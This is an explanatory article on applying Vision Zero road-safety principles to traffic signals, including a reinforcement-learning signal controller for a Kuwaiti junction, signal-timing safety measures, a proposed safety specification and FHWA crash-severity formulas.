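# Vision Zero as an objective for automated traffic signals

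## Vision Zero, traffic signals and controllers that learn

Vision Zero is the road safety principle that traffic should kill or seriously injure no one, and that society may not trade life and health for other benefits, such as quicker journeys. The Swedish parliament adopted it in 1997, and many other countries and cities have since adopted it in some form. It is relevant to traffic signals because they control who enters a junction, when, and across whose path. For most of the history of traffic signals, engineers set their timing by hand or by simple rules. Some newer systems use a learned controller, which is software that learns its timing by trial and error in a simulated junction. The software needs a score to improve, usually one based on how low delays are or how short queues are.

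Making Vision Zero the objective of a signal means replacing or constraining that score with something that expresses the principle. The fit is awkward because Vision Zero is an ethical claim about a whole road system, conceived with roads, cars and speed limits in mind, while a learned controller gets one number each time it makes a decision. How much of the claim can be expressed in that number, or in a rule placed around it, depends on exactly what Sweden decided and on how signals and their software work.

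### What Sweden decided in 1997

Before 1997, road safety planners in Sweden typically compared the cost of a safety measure with the money value of the lives it would save. Investigators traced about 95% of crashes to a road user's mistake, which made education and policing look like the natural remedies. The Road Traffic Safety Bill, passed by a large majority in October 1997, broke with both approaches. Its starting point, according to *Vision Zero* (1999) by Claes Tingvall and Narelle Haworth, is that "It can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" while moving within the road system. Tingvall was one of the policy's architects, and he and Haworth wrote the paper to explain it to engineers and police in Melbourne.

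In their account, zero describes the finished system, not a target for any particular year. Planners are supposed to work backwards from that system rather than start from last year's crashes.

Vision Zero aims to eliminate deaths and injuries from which the victim does not physically recover within a certain period, rather than all crashes. It largely disregards dented cars and ordinary bruises. Researchers who need a more precise definition of "serious injury" often use a rating of 3 or more on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 for minor injuries to 6 for the most severe. By Vision Zero's standard, a junction with more crashes can be safer than one with fewer, provided that no crash there can do lasting harm.

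Two "ethical rules" guide those who build the system. The first, as Tingvall and Haworth give it, forbids exchanging life and health "for other benefits within the society". The second requires builders, after every death or serious injury, to take whatever steps are necessary to prevent a similar event. The first rule is the difficult one for software, because any score that adds up safety and delay sets a rate for trading one against the other.

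Vision Zero also redistributes responsibility. In most legal systems, road users carry nearly all of it because they have a general duty to avoid accidents, so after any accident somebody has by definition broken the law. Tingvall and Haworth quote a different, three-part division.

1. The system designers, meaning those who design, build and run roads, vehicles and traffic rules, always bear the ultimate responsibility for how the system works and so for how safe it is.
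2. Road users are responsible for following the rules that the designers set.
3. If road users fail to follow them, through lack of knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if injuries occur anyway, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

The third part matters most here. A driver who runs a red light has broken a rule and may well face a penalty, but responsibility then goes back to the designers, who have to ask why running that light could kill someone. An engineer who sets signal timings is plainly a designer in this sense, and so, presumably, is anyone who writes the score from which a controller learns its timings.

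Tingvall and Haworth's most radical claim is that mobility is a function of safety, whereas ordinary transport policy treats the two as separate goods to be balanced. Engineers first establish what forces a crash on a given road would put on the human body, then derive the permissible speed from them. Safer roads and cars allow a higher speed. If nobody improves an unsafe road, the speed has to come down. Slowing the traffic or keeping some of it out is always a quick way to make an unsafe road safe.

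Behind this lies a simple model of injury. Harm to the body depends on mechanical force roughly as harm from a poison depends on the dose, and below some threshold the harm is not serious. The engineering approach built on this idea, which keeps crash forces within what people can bear, now goes by the name Safe System. Tingvall and Haworth translate the thresholds into travel speeds:

| Type of road and traffic | Possible long-term maximum travel speed |
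|---|---|
| Places where cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 km/h |
| Intersections where one car can hit another from the side | 50 km/h |
| Roads where cars can collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| Roads where neither a side nor a frontal impact between vehicles is possible | 100 km/h or more |

Side impacts have a lower limit than head-on ones because a car door has far less crushable structure than a bonnet. The figures assume vehicles of the best current design and seat belts on every occupant, and they describe a long-term end state. They limit speed, which Tingvall and Haworth use as their working measure of mobility. A signal mostly affects mobility through delay, the extra time people spend compared with passing freely. Applying the principle to waiting time is therefore an extension of the 1999 argument, perhaps a natural one, that still has to be made.

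### The record so far

Sweden has not reached zero. In 2025, 203 people died on its roads, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). That is ten fewer than in 2024 and the lowest figure since the end of the Second World War. Deaths per capita have fallen by 71% since 2000. A small part of the fall comes from a change in counting, because the statistics have systematically excluded suicides only since 2010. There were 21 such deaths in 2024, according to *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) from Trafikverket, the national transport administration. Police also recorded more than 1,500 injuries in 2025 that they classified as serious.

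Vision Zero has no deadline, but Sweden has set interim targets. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021) lists the current ones, which are to halve deaths by 2030 from the 2017–19 average and to cut serious injuries by a quarter. The target for deaths is no more than 133, and Trafikverket's summary shows that the 2024 total was above the path to it. Getting from 203 to 133 would take a further fall of about a third in five years.

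Swedish figures are still very good by international standards. Sweden and Norway shared the lowest rate in Europe in 2025, at 19 deaths per million residents against an average of 43, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe’s sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026). It is harder to say how much of this Vision Zero explains, because Swedish road deaths were already falling before 1997 and cars have become safer in countries that never adopted the principle. The national total is also a poor guide to signals, which are scarce where most of the deaths occur. Trafikanalys places 73% of the 2025 deaths outside built-up areas, most often on roads with limits of 70 or 80 km/h.

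Helsinki is the usual example for city streets. The city, which has almost 690,000 inhabitants, went twelve months without a road death, as Heinz reported in *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (2025). The last death before that period was in July 2024, so the twelve months span two calendar years, and four people had died earlier in 2024. This is still a large improvement on the 1980s, when the city lost roughly 20 to 30 people a year, according to Mehmet's *City of Helsinki records zero pedestrian fatalities in 2019* (2020).

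Roni Utriainen, a traffic engineer for the city, considers lower speed limits the main cause. More than half of Helsinki's streets now have a limit of 30 km/h, the figure in the first row of the table above, and about 60 fixed camera points help enforce limits, mainly on faster roads. But Vision Zero also covers serious injuries, which can still occur in a year without deaths. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If deaths occur independently, a city with an underlying average of two a year will still have a year without deaths about one time in seven.

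Most American cities have done worse. Many set a date for reaching zero, which Tingvall and Haworth had advised against. Chicago announced in 2012 that it would get there in ten years. San Francisco and Washington chose 2024, and Los Angeles chose 2025. All those dates have passed, and people still die on the streets of all four cities. Washington had 52 traffic deaths in 2023, the most in sixteen years and only a year before its deadline.

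New York began its Vision Zero programme in 2014. The city's new plan, *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026), credits the first decade with saving hundreds of lives and bringing deaths to historic lows, but also announces a "reset" and allows another ten years to eliminate deaths and serious injuries. Smaller places have done better, and one Boston suburb has had no fatal crash since 2022, according to a June 2026 item in Streetsblog USA's *Vision Zero Archives*.

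These cities were working against a national rise in road deaths, from 35,484 in 2015 to 36,640 in 2025, or 3%, according to TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). Deaths peaked in between, at 43,230 in 2021. Deaths per mile fell by 4% over the decade because Americans drove more. Pedestrian deaths rose by 5% between 2020 and 2025, to 6,529. Vision Zero as a principle never had a deadline, so missing one does not refute it. The missed dates do suggest that a council can adopt the name far faster than it can rebuild its junctions, and software could likewise take the name without the changes needed to meet the aim.

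### How a signal works

A traffic signal gives conflicting streams of traffic separate times to use the same space. For example, Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated a junction on the Second Ring Road in Kuwait and trained a controller to run it. An east–west arterial with four lanes in each direction crosses a north–south road with two lanes in each direction. Traffic drives on the right, so left-turning cars cut across oncoming traffic.

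The signal works through four phases. A phase is a part of the signal's programme in which a given set of movements has green:

1. east–west traffic going straight on or turning right;
2. east–west traffic turning left;
3. north–south traffic going straight on or turning right;
4. north–south traffic turning left.

A cycle is one full round of the four. A clearance interval, usually in two parts, separates one green from the next. The first part is the yellow, which marks the end of the green and has to last long enough for drivers too close to stop to continue through. At 50 km/h a car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, the length of the yellow in Kuwait. Many signals then add an all-red, a second or two when every approach has red, so that the last car can clear the junction before cross traffic moves. Alsaqabi's programme specifies only the yellow.

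The left turns at this junction are protected, which means they have green in phases 2 and 4 while all conflicting traffic has red. If an engineer merged phases 1 and 2, left turns off the arterial would become permitted turns, and drivers would get green at the same time as oncoming traffic and have to find a gap in it, across four lanes. Right turns are also permitted turns where the walk signal runs with the green for parallel traffic, as it commonly does at junctions with pedestrian crossings, and drivers must give way to anyone on the crossing.

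Engineers accept permitted turns because each additional phase adds a clearance interval and makes the other movements wait. The Kuwaiti greens last between 15 and 60 seconds. With all four at their shortest, the cycle takes 72 seconds, of which 12, or a sixth, are yellow. With all four at their longest, it takes 252 seconds and yellow accounts for only about a twentieth, but a driver who has just missed a green waits more than three minutes for the next. Signal timing is mostly a matter of balancing these quantities. Measures that protect people, such as a longer all-red or a separate turning phase, also take time from the cycle.

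### From fixed plans to adaptive timing

Fixed-time control is the oldest way of setting green times and still among the most common. An engineer uses past traffic counts to work out a plan offline and loads it into the signal, which repeats it regardless of current traffic. This is cheap and predictable, but it makes people wait at red lights late at night when nobody is coming the other way.

Actuated control adds detectors, typically wire loops under the road surface or radar, and a rule for using them. Alsaqabi's version sets each green by a formula. If Q is the number of stationary cars waiting for the phase about to be served, the green in seconds is

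g = 15 + 45 × min(Q/50, 1)

An empty approach gets the minimum green of 15 seconds, twenty waiting cars get 33, and fifty or more get the full 60. Many real signals instead extend the green for as long as cars keep passing over the detector. In both cases an engineer has written the rule in advance, and anyone can read it.

Adaptive systems, the best known of which are SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimization Technique) and SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), came into use in the late twentieth century. They use flow data from many sensors to keep adjusting the timings across a network of signals. Alsaqabi puts the reduction in travel time at up to 10–20% when engineers have calibrated the systems properly, and notes that they need dense sensors, central computers and regular human attention. They optimise timings using procedures that people designed, and they do not change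 those procedures in response to experience.

### How a controller learns its timing

In reinforcement learning, the programmer specifies what the software can measure, what it may do and how to score the outcome, instead of writing the rule by hand. An algorithm then searches for behaviour that scores well. The Kuwaiti junction has all of these parts, which have standard names in the field.

The *state* is the information the controller uses to make a decision. Here it consists of the number of stationary cars in each lane and their accumulated waiting time, along with which phase is green and how long it has been green. The *action* is the length of the green, which the controller sets at the start of each one to between 15 and 60 seconds. The controller cannot change the order of the phases or the three-second yellow.

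The *reward* is the number that comes back after each action. With the weights that Alsaqabi chose, it is

r = 0.3 N − 0.3 Q − 0.3 (W/10)

Here N is the number of cars that cleared the junction during the interval, Q is now the number of stationary cars per lane across the whole junction, and W is their waiting time per lane. If 30 cars get through during one green, while the average lane holds 5 stationary cars that have waited a combined 100 seconds, the reward is 9 − 1.5 − 3 = 4.5. A longer green might let 40 cars through but leave 9 cars per lane with a combined wait of 250 seconds, and the reward would drop to 12 − 2.7 − 7.5 = 1.8. Over many such comparisons, the algorithm learns when a longer green increases the reward.

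The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, multiplying each reward by 0.995 for every step into the future. A reward that arrives a hundred decisions from now therefore still counts for about 61% of its full value. Later rewards matter because a choice that maximises the immediate reward can leave a queue that takes many cycles to clear.

The *policy* maps states to actions, so it determines everything the controller does. In Kuwait it is a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. Its settings are arbitrary at first, so it times the lights badly. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, runs the policy for a while and compares the results with a second network's predictions. It then adjusts the policy to make choices that did better than predicted more likely and those that did worse less likely. A cap on the size of each adjustment keeps one lucky or unlucky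 batch of experience from undoing earlier learning.

Nobody would let software learn this way on a real street, so it trains in a simulator. Alsaqabi used SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), which moves individual vehicles second by second according to models of how drivers follow one another and change lanes. The layout came from OpenStreetMap, and the traffic volumes came from counts by underground sensors at the real junction. Training ran for 500,000 steps. If each step is one green light, that is roughly a hundred days to a year of simulated traffic. The policy is fixed after training and would run on the street without learning further.

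In the simulation, all vehicles are identical passenger cars and every driver obeys the signal, so nobody runs a red light or creeps over the stop line. Alsaqabi lists these simplifications among the sources of uncertainty about real streets. They are tolerable in a study of queues, but they would exclude much of what a study of safety needs to examine.

The controller does well on the aims it was designed for. It cut average delay by 46% compared with the fixed plan and by 34% compared with the actuated rule, where delay includes only the time cars were practically at a standstill. The other metrics were queue length, the number of cars served, fuel and emissions. None of them measures crash risk, and neither does any term in the reward. This is typical of the field. Alsaqabi notes that rewards encode aims such as less delay, shorter queues or more vehicles served.

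The safety constraints come from the engineer rather than from learning. The engineer fixes the order of the phases, protects the left turns, and sets the length of the yellow and the limits on the greens. The algorithm chooses within those constraints, but its choices still affect safety. The junction goes through 200 yellows an hour with the shortest greens and about 57 with the longest, and at each one the approaching drivers have to decide whether to brake or carry on. The number of yellows affects the reward only through its effect on the queues.

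## What Vision Zero asks of a signalised junction

Road authorities often judge a junction by its crashes, because crashes are frequent enough to count. Under Vision Zero, the measure is deaths and serious injuries. The two measures can rank junctions in opposite orders. In an invented example, drivers at one junction collide 20 times a year at low speed, and one collision in 200 kills or seriously injures someone, which is one such collision a decade. At a second junction, drivers collide only 5 times a year, but fast and side-on, and one collision in 10 kills or seriously injures someone. That is one every two years, five times the rate at the first junction, although the second has a quarter as many crashes.

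Tingvall and Haworth say designers can reduce that harm by preventing the collision or by keeping its force within what the body can tolerate. A traffic signal does almost nothing to limit force. It keeps crossing streams of traffic apart as long as everybody obeys it, but it lets drivers with a green light go through at full speed, so a crash is likely to be severe when the separation fails.

### Roundabouts instead of signals

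This reasoning led Sweden and the Netherlands, among other countries, to replace signals with roundabouts at many four-way junctions. Drivers have to slow down to get round the central island. They all circulate in the same direction, so cars tend to meet at a shallow angle rather than side-on or head-on. The National Academies' *Safe System Design* (2025), part of an American guide for road agencies, attributes the safety gain to these lower speeds and shallower angles.

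Drivers at a roundabout judge gaps and sometimes get it wrong, so minor collisions can become more common, though they don't always. Gross and colleagues (2013), whose work the National Academies cite, estimated that replacing signals with roundabouts at American junctions cut all crashes by about a fifth and crashes with injuries by about two-thirds. If so, a crash that still happened was less than half as likely to injure anyone. The injury estimate includes minor injuries, and most traffic at American junctions is motor traffic, so it is weaker evidence about serious injuries and about cyclists.

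*A Multilevel Model Approach for Investigating Individual Accident Characteristics* reports that pedestrians hit by cars suffer less severe injuries at junctions without signals than at junctions with them. The suggested explanation is that everyone takes more care without a light to show whose turn it is. But signals tend to be on wider, busier roads, and the study lists speed, traffic volume and the number of lanes as other possible causes. The finding is therefore only a reason to doubt that a signal makes a junction safe.

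Roundabouts need land and money. The National Academies put conversion to a single-lane roundabout in their highest cost band, $1 million or more. A single-lane roundabout also could not carry the traffic of a road like the Kuwaiti arterial, which has four lanes in each direction, so many of the busiest junctions will keep their signals for a long time.

### Where signals rank

The US Federal Highway Administration has turned the Safe System approach into a ranking of measures. Hopwood, Little and Gaines (2024), in *Safe System Roadway Design Hierarchy*, modelled the ranking on the hierarchy of controls in workplace safety, where removing a hazard ranks above warning people about it.

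| Tier | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove severe conflicts | Roundabouts, physically separate paths for cyclists |
| 2 | Reduce vehicle speeds | Raised crossings, narrower lanes, speed cameras |
| 3 | Manage conflicts in time | Traffic signals, head starts for pedestrians |
| 4 | Increase attentiveness and awareness | More visible crossings, reflective borders on signals |

Roundabouts also belong in Tier 2, because they slow traffic. Signals are in Tier 3 because they separate cars and people only in time, on the same piece of road. Hopwood and colleagues tell engineers to consider Tier 1 first and to move down the list when its measures are not feasible. Their general rule is that physical changes work better than changes that depend on people making safe decisions. For example, a kerb slows even a drunk driver who fails to notice a red light or chooses not to brake for it.

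In St James, Minnesota, the state applied this thinking to a highway carrying 5,000 to 7,000 vehicles a day. It replaced the signals at two intersections with mini-roundabouts, removed a traffic lane and narrowed the others, and speeds fell. Hopwood and colleagues also allow lower-tier measures as interim solutions when time or money is short, and they list cost and community input among the factors that agencies may weigh. This approach is more flexible than the rule against trading life and health for other benefits.

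A signal is therefore a third-tier measure even with perfect timing. Better timing still matters because it is cheaper and quicker than rebuilding the junction.

### Turning traffic and people on foot

Most measures that make a signal safer cost somebody time, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a cycle lasts C seconds and a driver's approach has no green for r of them. If cars arrive evenly, a driver has a chance of r/C of having to stop and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the average wait over all drivers is

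w = r²/(2C)

The formula leaves out the queue ahead, so it understates delay in heavy traffic. With all four Kuwaiti greens at their 15-second minimum, C is 72 and r is 57, and a driver going straight on waits 22.6 seconds on average.

That figure already includes protected left turns. With permitted turns off the arterial, the shortest cycle would drop to 54 seconds and the average wait on the arterial to 14.1 seconds. Protection therefore adds about eight and a half seconds to the average wait for drivers going straight on. Under Vision Zero, protection is still an easy choice, because misjudging a gap in oncoming traffic leads to a high-speed side impact.

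The same principle applies to pedestrians who share a green with turning drivers. A split phase gives the two groups separate greens. Streetsblog NYC, in *The Missing Piece in DOT’s Left-Turn Safety Plan* (2016), called the method highly effective and criticised New York for not committing to it. *Interventions to reduce pedestrian road traffic injuries*, a systematic review, lists a 2013 study by Chen in which pedestrian crashes fell by 25% at junctions with split phases relative to comparison sites. Chance could explain that difference, so the case for split phases rests more on the fact that they separate pedestrians from turning traffic than on crash data.

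New York relied on a milder measure, the leading pedestrian interval, which lets people on foot start crossing several seconds before parallel traffic gets a green. By the time drivers begin to turn, most of those who were waiting are well out on the crossing, where drivers can see them. Anyone who steps off the kerb later still shares the green with turning cars.

The evidence for head starts is the best for any measure in this group, though estimates of their effect vary widely:

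- Morrison and colleagues compared junctions with and without head starts among 6,003 in New York, using data from 2013 to 2018. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *New York City Intersections See One-Third Fewer Pedestrian Injuries* gives the result as 33% fewer pedestrian injuries, fatal and non-fatal together, and 65% fewer fatal pedestrian crashes in daylight.
- The city's transport department studied 104 junctions in 2016 and found nearly 40% fewer deaths and severe injuries among pedestrians and cyclists, according to Planetizen's *On the Life-Saving Potential of Leading Pedestrian Intervals* (2018).
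- Later city data, which Planetizen's *Which Road Safety Interventions Work Best?* (2022) summarises, showed serious injuries and deaths among all road users down by 30% or more.
- An analysis by the New York City Council put the fall in pedestrian casualties at only 13%.

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different outcomes, and casualties include many minor injuries. Site selection may also matter, because cities tend to treat junctions after a run of bad years, and some of those junctions would have improved anyway. None of the studies was a randomised trial, but all four estimates are in the same direction. It seems reasonable to expect a worthwhile reduction that still leaves more than half of the injuries.

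Morrison describes the effect on drivers as a seven-second delay. At the Kuwaiti junction, a seven-second head start in each of the two phases for straight-on traffic would lengthen the shortest cycle from 72 to 86 seconds and raise the average wait on the arterial from 22.6 to 29.3 seconds.

### New York's signal programme

New York has used head starts more widely than any other American city. According to the city's preliminary management report for fiscal 2019, it had 2,483 by early 2018 and activated another 394 between July and October of that year, when it also retimed the signals on 14 major corridors for safety. Its management report for fiscal 2025 shows a further 2,006 over five fiscal years, recently at a little over 300 a year.

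The low cost of head starts explains much of this. In 2022 the mayor promised to use the city's "full toolkit" of street designs at 1,000 intersections. Much of that promise had been for raised crossings and other physical changes. Streetsblog NYC, in *Promises Promises Get Stuff Done Mayor Far Behind on His Vow* (2022), checked the 395 intersections finished by that September and found that 356 (90%) had received a head start.

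Pedestrian deaths in the city have fallen by more than 42% since Vision Zero began there, according to a July 2026 release from its transport department. Most of that fall came early. During the five years in which the city added those 2,006 head starts, annual pedestrian deaths fell only from 121 to 110. Heavier vehicles or more traffic could have offset the effect of the later head starts, so without a comparison group it is unclear whether they failed. The small drop still suggests that a city cannot reach zero deaths by repeating one timing change.

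### Yellow and all-red times

A yellow that is too short traps careful drivers. Engineers commonly calculate its length as

Y = t + v/(2a)

where v is the approach speed, t is the driver's reaction time, usually one second, and a is a comfortable rate of braking, about 3 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the formula gives 3.3 seconds. The Kuwaiti yellow lasts three.

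A driver at 50 km/h needs about 46 metres to stop but covers only about 42 during the yellow. A driver who is between 42 and 46 metres from the line when the light turns yellow can therefore neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before red. At 70 km/h, this zone is about 24 metres long instead of 4. Speeding drivers create most of the problem for themselves, but under Vision Zero the engineer still has to deal with it.

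The length of the all-red depends on the width of the junction. A car crossing the Kuwaiti arterial has to clear eight lanes. If each lane is 3.5 metres wide, the stop line and crossing add 7 metres, and the car is 5 metres long, it has to travel 40 metres, which takes 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h.

Hopwood and colleagues list yellow timing among the Federal Highway Administration's proven safety measures. The agency credits well-timed yellow lights with 36 to 50% less red-light running and about 12% fewer injury crashes, a modest gain for a change that needs no new equipment. Adding a three-second all-red interval after every phase would lengthen the shortest Kuwaiti cycle by 12 seconds and the average wait on the arterial by about six seconds.

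The crash count can mislead here as well. Each time the lights change, some drivers stop suddenly, and the driver behind may hit them. A timing that caused a few more slow rear-end collisions but prevented one fast side impact would be better under Vision Zero, even though it raised the crash total.

### Using signals to slow traffic

A signal can change how fast people choose to drive, though it cannot directly control how hard a car hits. In a green wave, each signal turns green a fixed time after the previous one. This interval is the distance between the signals divided by the intended speed. With junctions 80 metres apart, a wave at 24 km/h needs an interval of 12 seconds. A driver doing 40 km/h covers the distance in about seven seconds, so they reach the next light before it turns green and gain nothing by speeding.

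New York set such a wave at 15 mph (24 km/h) on Third Avenue in early 2025, mainly to reduce conflicts between cyclists and pedestrians. According to NYC DOT's *3rd Avenue Green Wave* (2026), vehicle speeds fell overnight and stayed about the same between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., when traffic was presumably already slow. Bus speeds did not noticeably change. At two junctions where the department filmed cyclists before and after the change, the share arriving on green rose from 81% to 85%, and the share riding towards a red without slowing fell from 8% to 4.5%.

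These measurements are of behaviour rather than injuries, and the filming covered only two junctions. The slower wave seems to add almost no delay, and the department says it made room for more split phases without further delay. The department planned waves on three more corridors for summer 2026. Learned controllers may be hard to combine with this method, because a wave depends on every signal keeping to a shared rhythm, and a controller that picks each green separately would keep disrupting it.

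Late at night there are too few cars for a wave to hold anyone back, so a signal that rests on green for the main road gives a speeding driver no reason to slow down. A signal that rests on red keeps every approach at red until a car comes near. Albuquerque and Portland, Oregon, have added speed sensors to such signals, as McMurray (2026) describes in *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights*. A driver at or below the limit gets a green much earlier, while a driver above it has to brake for a red.

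Albuquerque has used the system since 2023, and it now covers Lead and Coal avenues, two parallel one-way streets through a residential area. The city credits it with a dramatic drop in crashes and injuries, but McMurray's report gives no figure, and the city also installed three speed cameras nearby. Portland started in May 2024 at a junction on Powell Boulevard, its second deadliest street. The signal used to rest on green and now rests on red from 10 p.m. until the early morning, according to BikePortland's *Red light for everyone is now default at one Portland intersection* (2024). Average speed fell from 39 to 30 mph (63 to 48 km/h). At the lower speed a car has about 40% less kinetic energy, but 30 mph is still well above the 20 mph maximum that the National Academies recommend where cars can hit pedestrians.

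The only crash figure comes from North Carolina, where a 2023 study of five roads found 43% fewer crashes after signals began resting on red around the clock. Those signals had no speed sensors, and the figure covers crashes of every severity, so it supports the general idea of resting on red more than Albuquerque's version of it.

David Hurwitz, who leads the evaluation in Portland, wants to know whether more drivers will run red lights, which could cancel the benefit. Jay Beeber of the National Motorists Association doubts that drivers will work out why the light stays red. A resident of the Albuquerque corridor said it is unfair that one speeding driver can turn the light red for everybody nearby.

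Drivers who keep to the speed limit should face little delay, since the road is nearly empty. Installation costs $20,000 to $100,000 per junction, depending on the age of the existing equipment, according to Portland Bureau of Transportation's *"Rest in red" traffic safety technology*. The Kuwaiti controller could not have learned this strategy because it cannot leave every approach on red.

### Crossing times and pedestrian waits

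Pedestrians need enough time to cross and a short wait before they can start. The evidence for giving them more crossing time is fairly strong. Chen's 2013 study, included in the systematic review, found that where engineers had lengthened the crossing time, pedestrian crashes fell by 51% relative to comparison sites, a result that chance is unlikely to explain.

The Kuwaiti minimum green of 15 seconds is sensible for a short queue of cars but would be dangerous for anyone on foot. Crossing eight lanes takes 28 seconds at one metre per second, a cautious walking speed that allows for older people. A pedestrian who set off at the start of the green would be just past the middle when it ended.

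Short waits matter because people who wait too long start to cross against the red. By the same formula, pedestrians who may set off only in a seven-second window wait an average of 29 seconds in a 72-second cycle and 119 seconds in the longest Kuwaiti cycle of 252 seconds. Direct crash evidence for shorter waits is harder to find, and a 2014 study by Chen in the same review found a favourable effect from longer cycles, possibly because they leave more time to cross. An engineer should therefore shorten the cycle by cutting green time for cars, not crossing time.

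### What timing cannot change

A junction's geometry determines how fast drivers can turn, the angle at which cars meet, and how many lanes pedestrians cross. A signal controller cannot change any of these. New York's Council found that turn calming, which slows turning drivers with physical devices such as rubber speed bumps, cut pedestrian casualties by 27%, about twice the reduction it found for head starts.

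The engineer also has no control over the vehicles. NYC DOT cites a 2023 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. It found that pickups, SUVs and vans with bonnets more than 40 inches high were 45% more likely to kill than vehicles with bonnets of 30 inches or less. New York City now aims to discourage oversized vehicles through pricing and parking policy. Until that works, the same signal timing will protect pedestrians less well as vehicles get taller.

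Some controllers can help when a driver runs a red at speed just as the lights change. They use radar to detect a car that will not stop and hold the all-red a little longer. But a car at 80 km/h covers 100 metres in four and a half seconds. If it arrives ten seconds into the red, cross traffic is already moving and the controller cannot stop that traffic in time. A collision would then happen at far above the 50 km/h that Tingvall and Haworth allow for a car struck from the side.

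Vision Zero holds designers responsible even for crashes in which a driver disobeys the signal, so a signalised junction can meet the standard only if something other than obedience to the signal keeps speeds down.

### A specification for the Kuwaiti junction

Alsaqabi's reward counts only cars. For this specification, suppose that each arm of the junction also has a pedestrian crossing, that lanes are 3.5 metres wide and that drivers approach at about 50 km/h.

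1. The operator judges the signal by deaths and serious injuries, and accepts more minor collisions if serious harm falls.
2. The road authority keeps cars at or below 50 km/h through the junction, and at or below 30 km/h wherever they can hit a person on foot. It does this with road design and cameras, because timing alone cannot guarantee it.
3. All left turns are protected, from oncoming traffic and from people on the crossings.
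4. Right-turning drivers have their own lane and a red arrow while people cross. They go at the same time as the protected left turns from the other road, whose paths they do not cross. If there is no room for the lane, pedestrians get a seven-second head start.
5. When someone asks to cross, the green lasts at least seven seconds plus one second for each metre of road. That makes 21 seconds for crossing the north–south road and 35 for the arterial.
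6. Each phase ends with 3.5 seconds of yellow and 3 seconds of all-red. Engineers recalculate both if approach speeds change.
7. No cycle lasts longer than 120 seconds, and the controller answers every request to cross within one cycle.
8. On quiet nights all approaches rest on red, and drivers within the limit get an early green.
9. Inside these limits the controller may set the greens, with a minimum of 15 seconds, to keep delay as low as it can.
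10. After any death or serious injury, engineers review every item on this list, including the lengths they had thought safe.

Item 4 needs a lane but no additional phase. The other items constrain the cycle considerably. If people ask to cross both roads, the minimum greens add up to 86 seconds and the clearance intervals to 26, so the shortest possible cycle is 112 seconds and the controller has eight seconds left to distribute. The arterial's straight-on traffic can then have green for at most 24% of the cycle, compared with 51% under Alsaqabi's limits. When nobody asks to cross the arterial, the 24% maximum rises to 41%.

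At rush hour this is a severe loss of capacity. It would be hard to defend in the United States, where agencies regularly design for the busiest 15 minutes and try to minimise drivers' delay, according to the National Academies. Under Vision Zero the authority is not allowed to recover the time by shortening the crossing. It can build a refuge in the middle of the arterial so that people cross in two stages, remove lanes, dig an underpass, or let less traffic through.

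## Scoring how badly a crash would injure

The speed caps in the Kuwaiti specification, 50 km/h in general and 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, come from Tingvall and Haworth's 1999 table. To check those speeds, or to let software compare two ways of running a junction, an engineer has to predict how much harm a crash would do.

In 2021, the US Federal Highway Administration published a way to calculate this, called Safe System for Intersections. *A Safe System-Based Framework and Analytical Methodology for Assessing Intersections* (Porter, Dunn and colleagues, 2021) is written for engineers choosing between junction designs at an early stage, when they may know little more than the speed limits, daily traffic and number of lanes.

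### Conflict points and exposure

A conflict point is a place where the paths of two road users meet. An ordinary four-way junction has 32 between vehicles: 16 where paths cross, 8 where they merge and 8 where they split. It has another 24 where a vehicle's path crosses that of someone walking or cycling. A roundabout has 20 between vehicles, of which only 4 are crossings, and 8 between vehicles and people walking or cycling.

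Exposure measures how much opportunity for a crash each point offers. It is the product of the two daily flows that pass through it:

I = Q₁ × Q₂

In one of Porter and colleagues' examples, 5,000 drivers a day go straight on and 2,500 oncoming drivers turn left across them, so the exposure is the product of the two flows, 12.5 million. Doubling both flows would quadruple it. The number has no natural unit and does not predict crashes, because it leaves out how often these encounters end in a collision.

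### Two cars

The severity score of a crash is the probability that it kills or seriously injures at least one person, where "serious" means 3 or more on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. For two cars, it depends on how abruptly the crash changes each car's velocity. With speeds S₁ and S₂ in miles per hour and an angle φ between the two directions of travel, the change is

ΔV = √(S₁² + S₂² − 2·S₁·S₂·cos φ) / 2

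When both cars travel in the same direction, φ is 0 and ΔV is half the difference between their speeds. In a head-on crash, φ is 180 degrees and ΔV is the average of the two speeds. Dividing by 2 assumes that the cars have equal mass, so their velocities change by the same amount.

The chance of death or serious injury in each car is then

p = (ΔV / 67.29)^3.79

and the chance for the crash as a whole is 2p − p², which avoids counting crashes with victims in both cars twice. The exponent makes the risk climb steeply. Twice the velocity change means about 14 times the risk.

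If two cars collide at right angles, both travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h), ΔV is 21.2 mph, p is 1.3%, and the severity score is 2.5%. If both are travelling 50% faster, at 45 mph (72 km/h), ΔV is 31.8 mph and the score is 11%, about four and a half times as high.

### A car and a pedestrian

For someone on foot, only the car's speed V matters, again in miles per hour:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(3.8432 − 0.1237V))

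| Crash | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian hit at 20 mph (32 km/h) | 20% |
| Pedestrian hit at 30 mph (48 km/h) | 47% |
| Pedestrian hit at 40 mph (64 km/h) | 75% |
| Two cars at right angles, both at 30 mph | 2.5% |
| Two cars at right angles, both at 45 mph | 11% |

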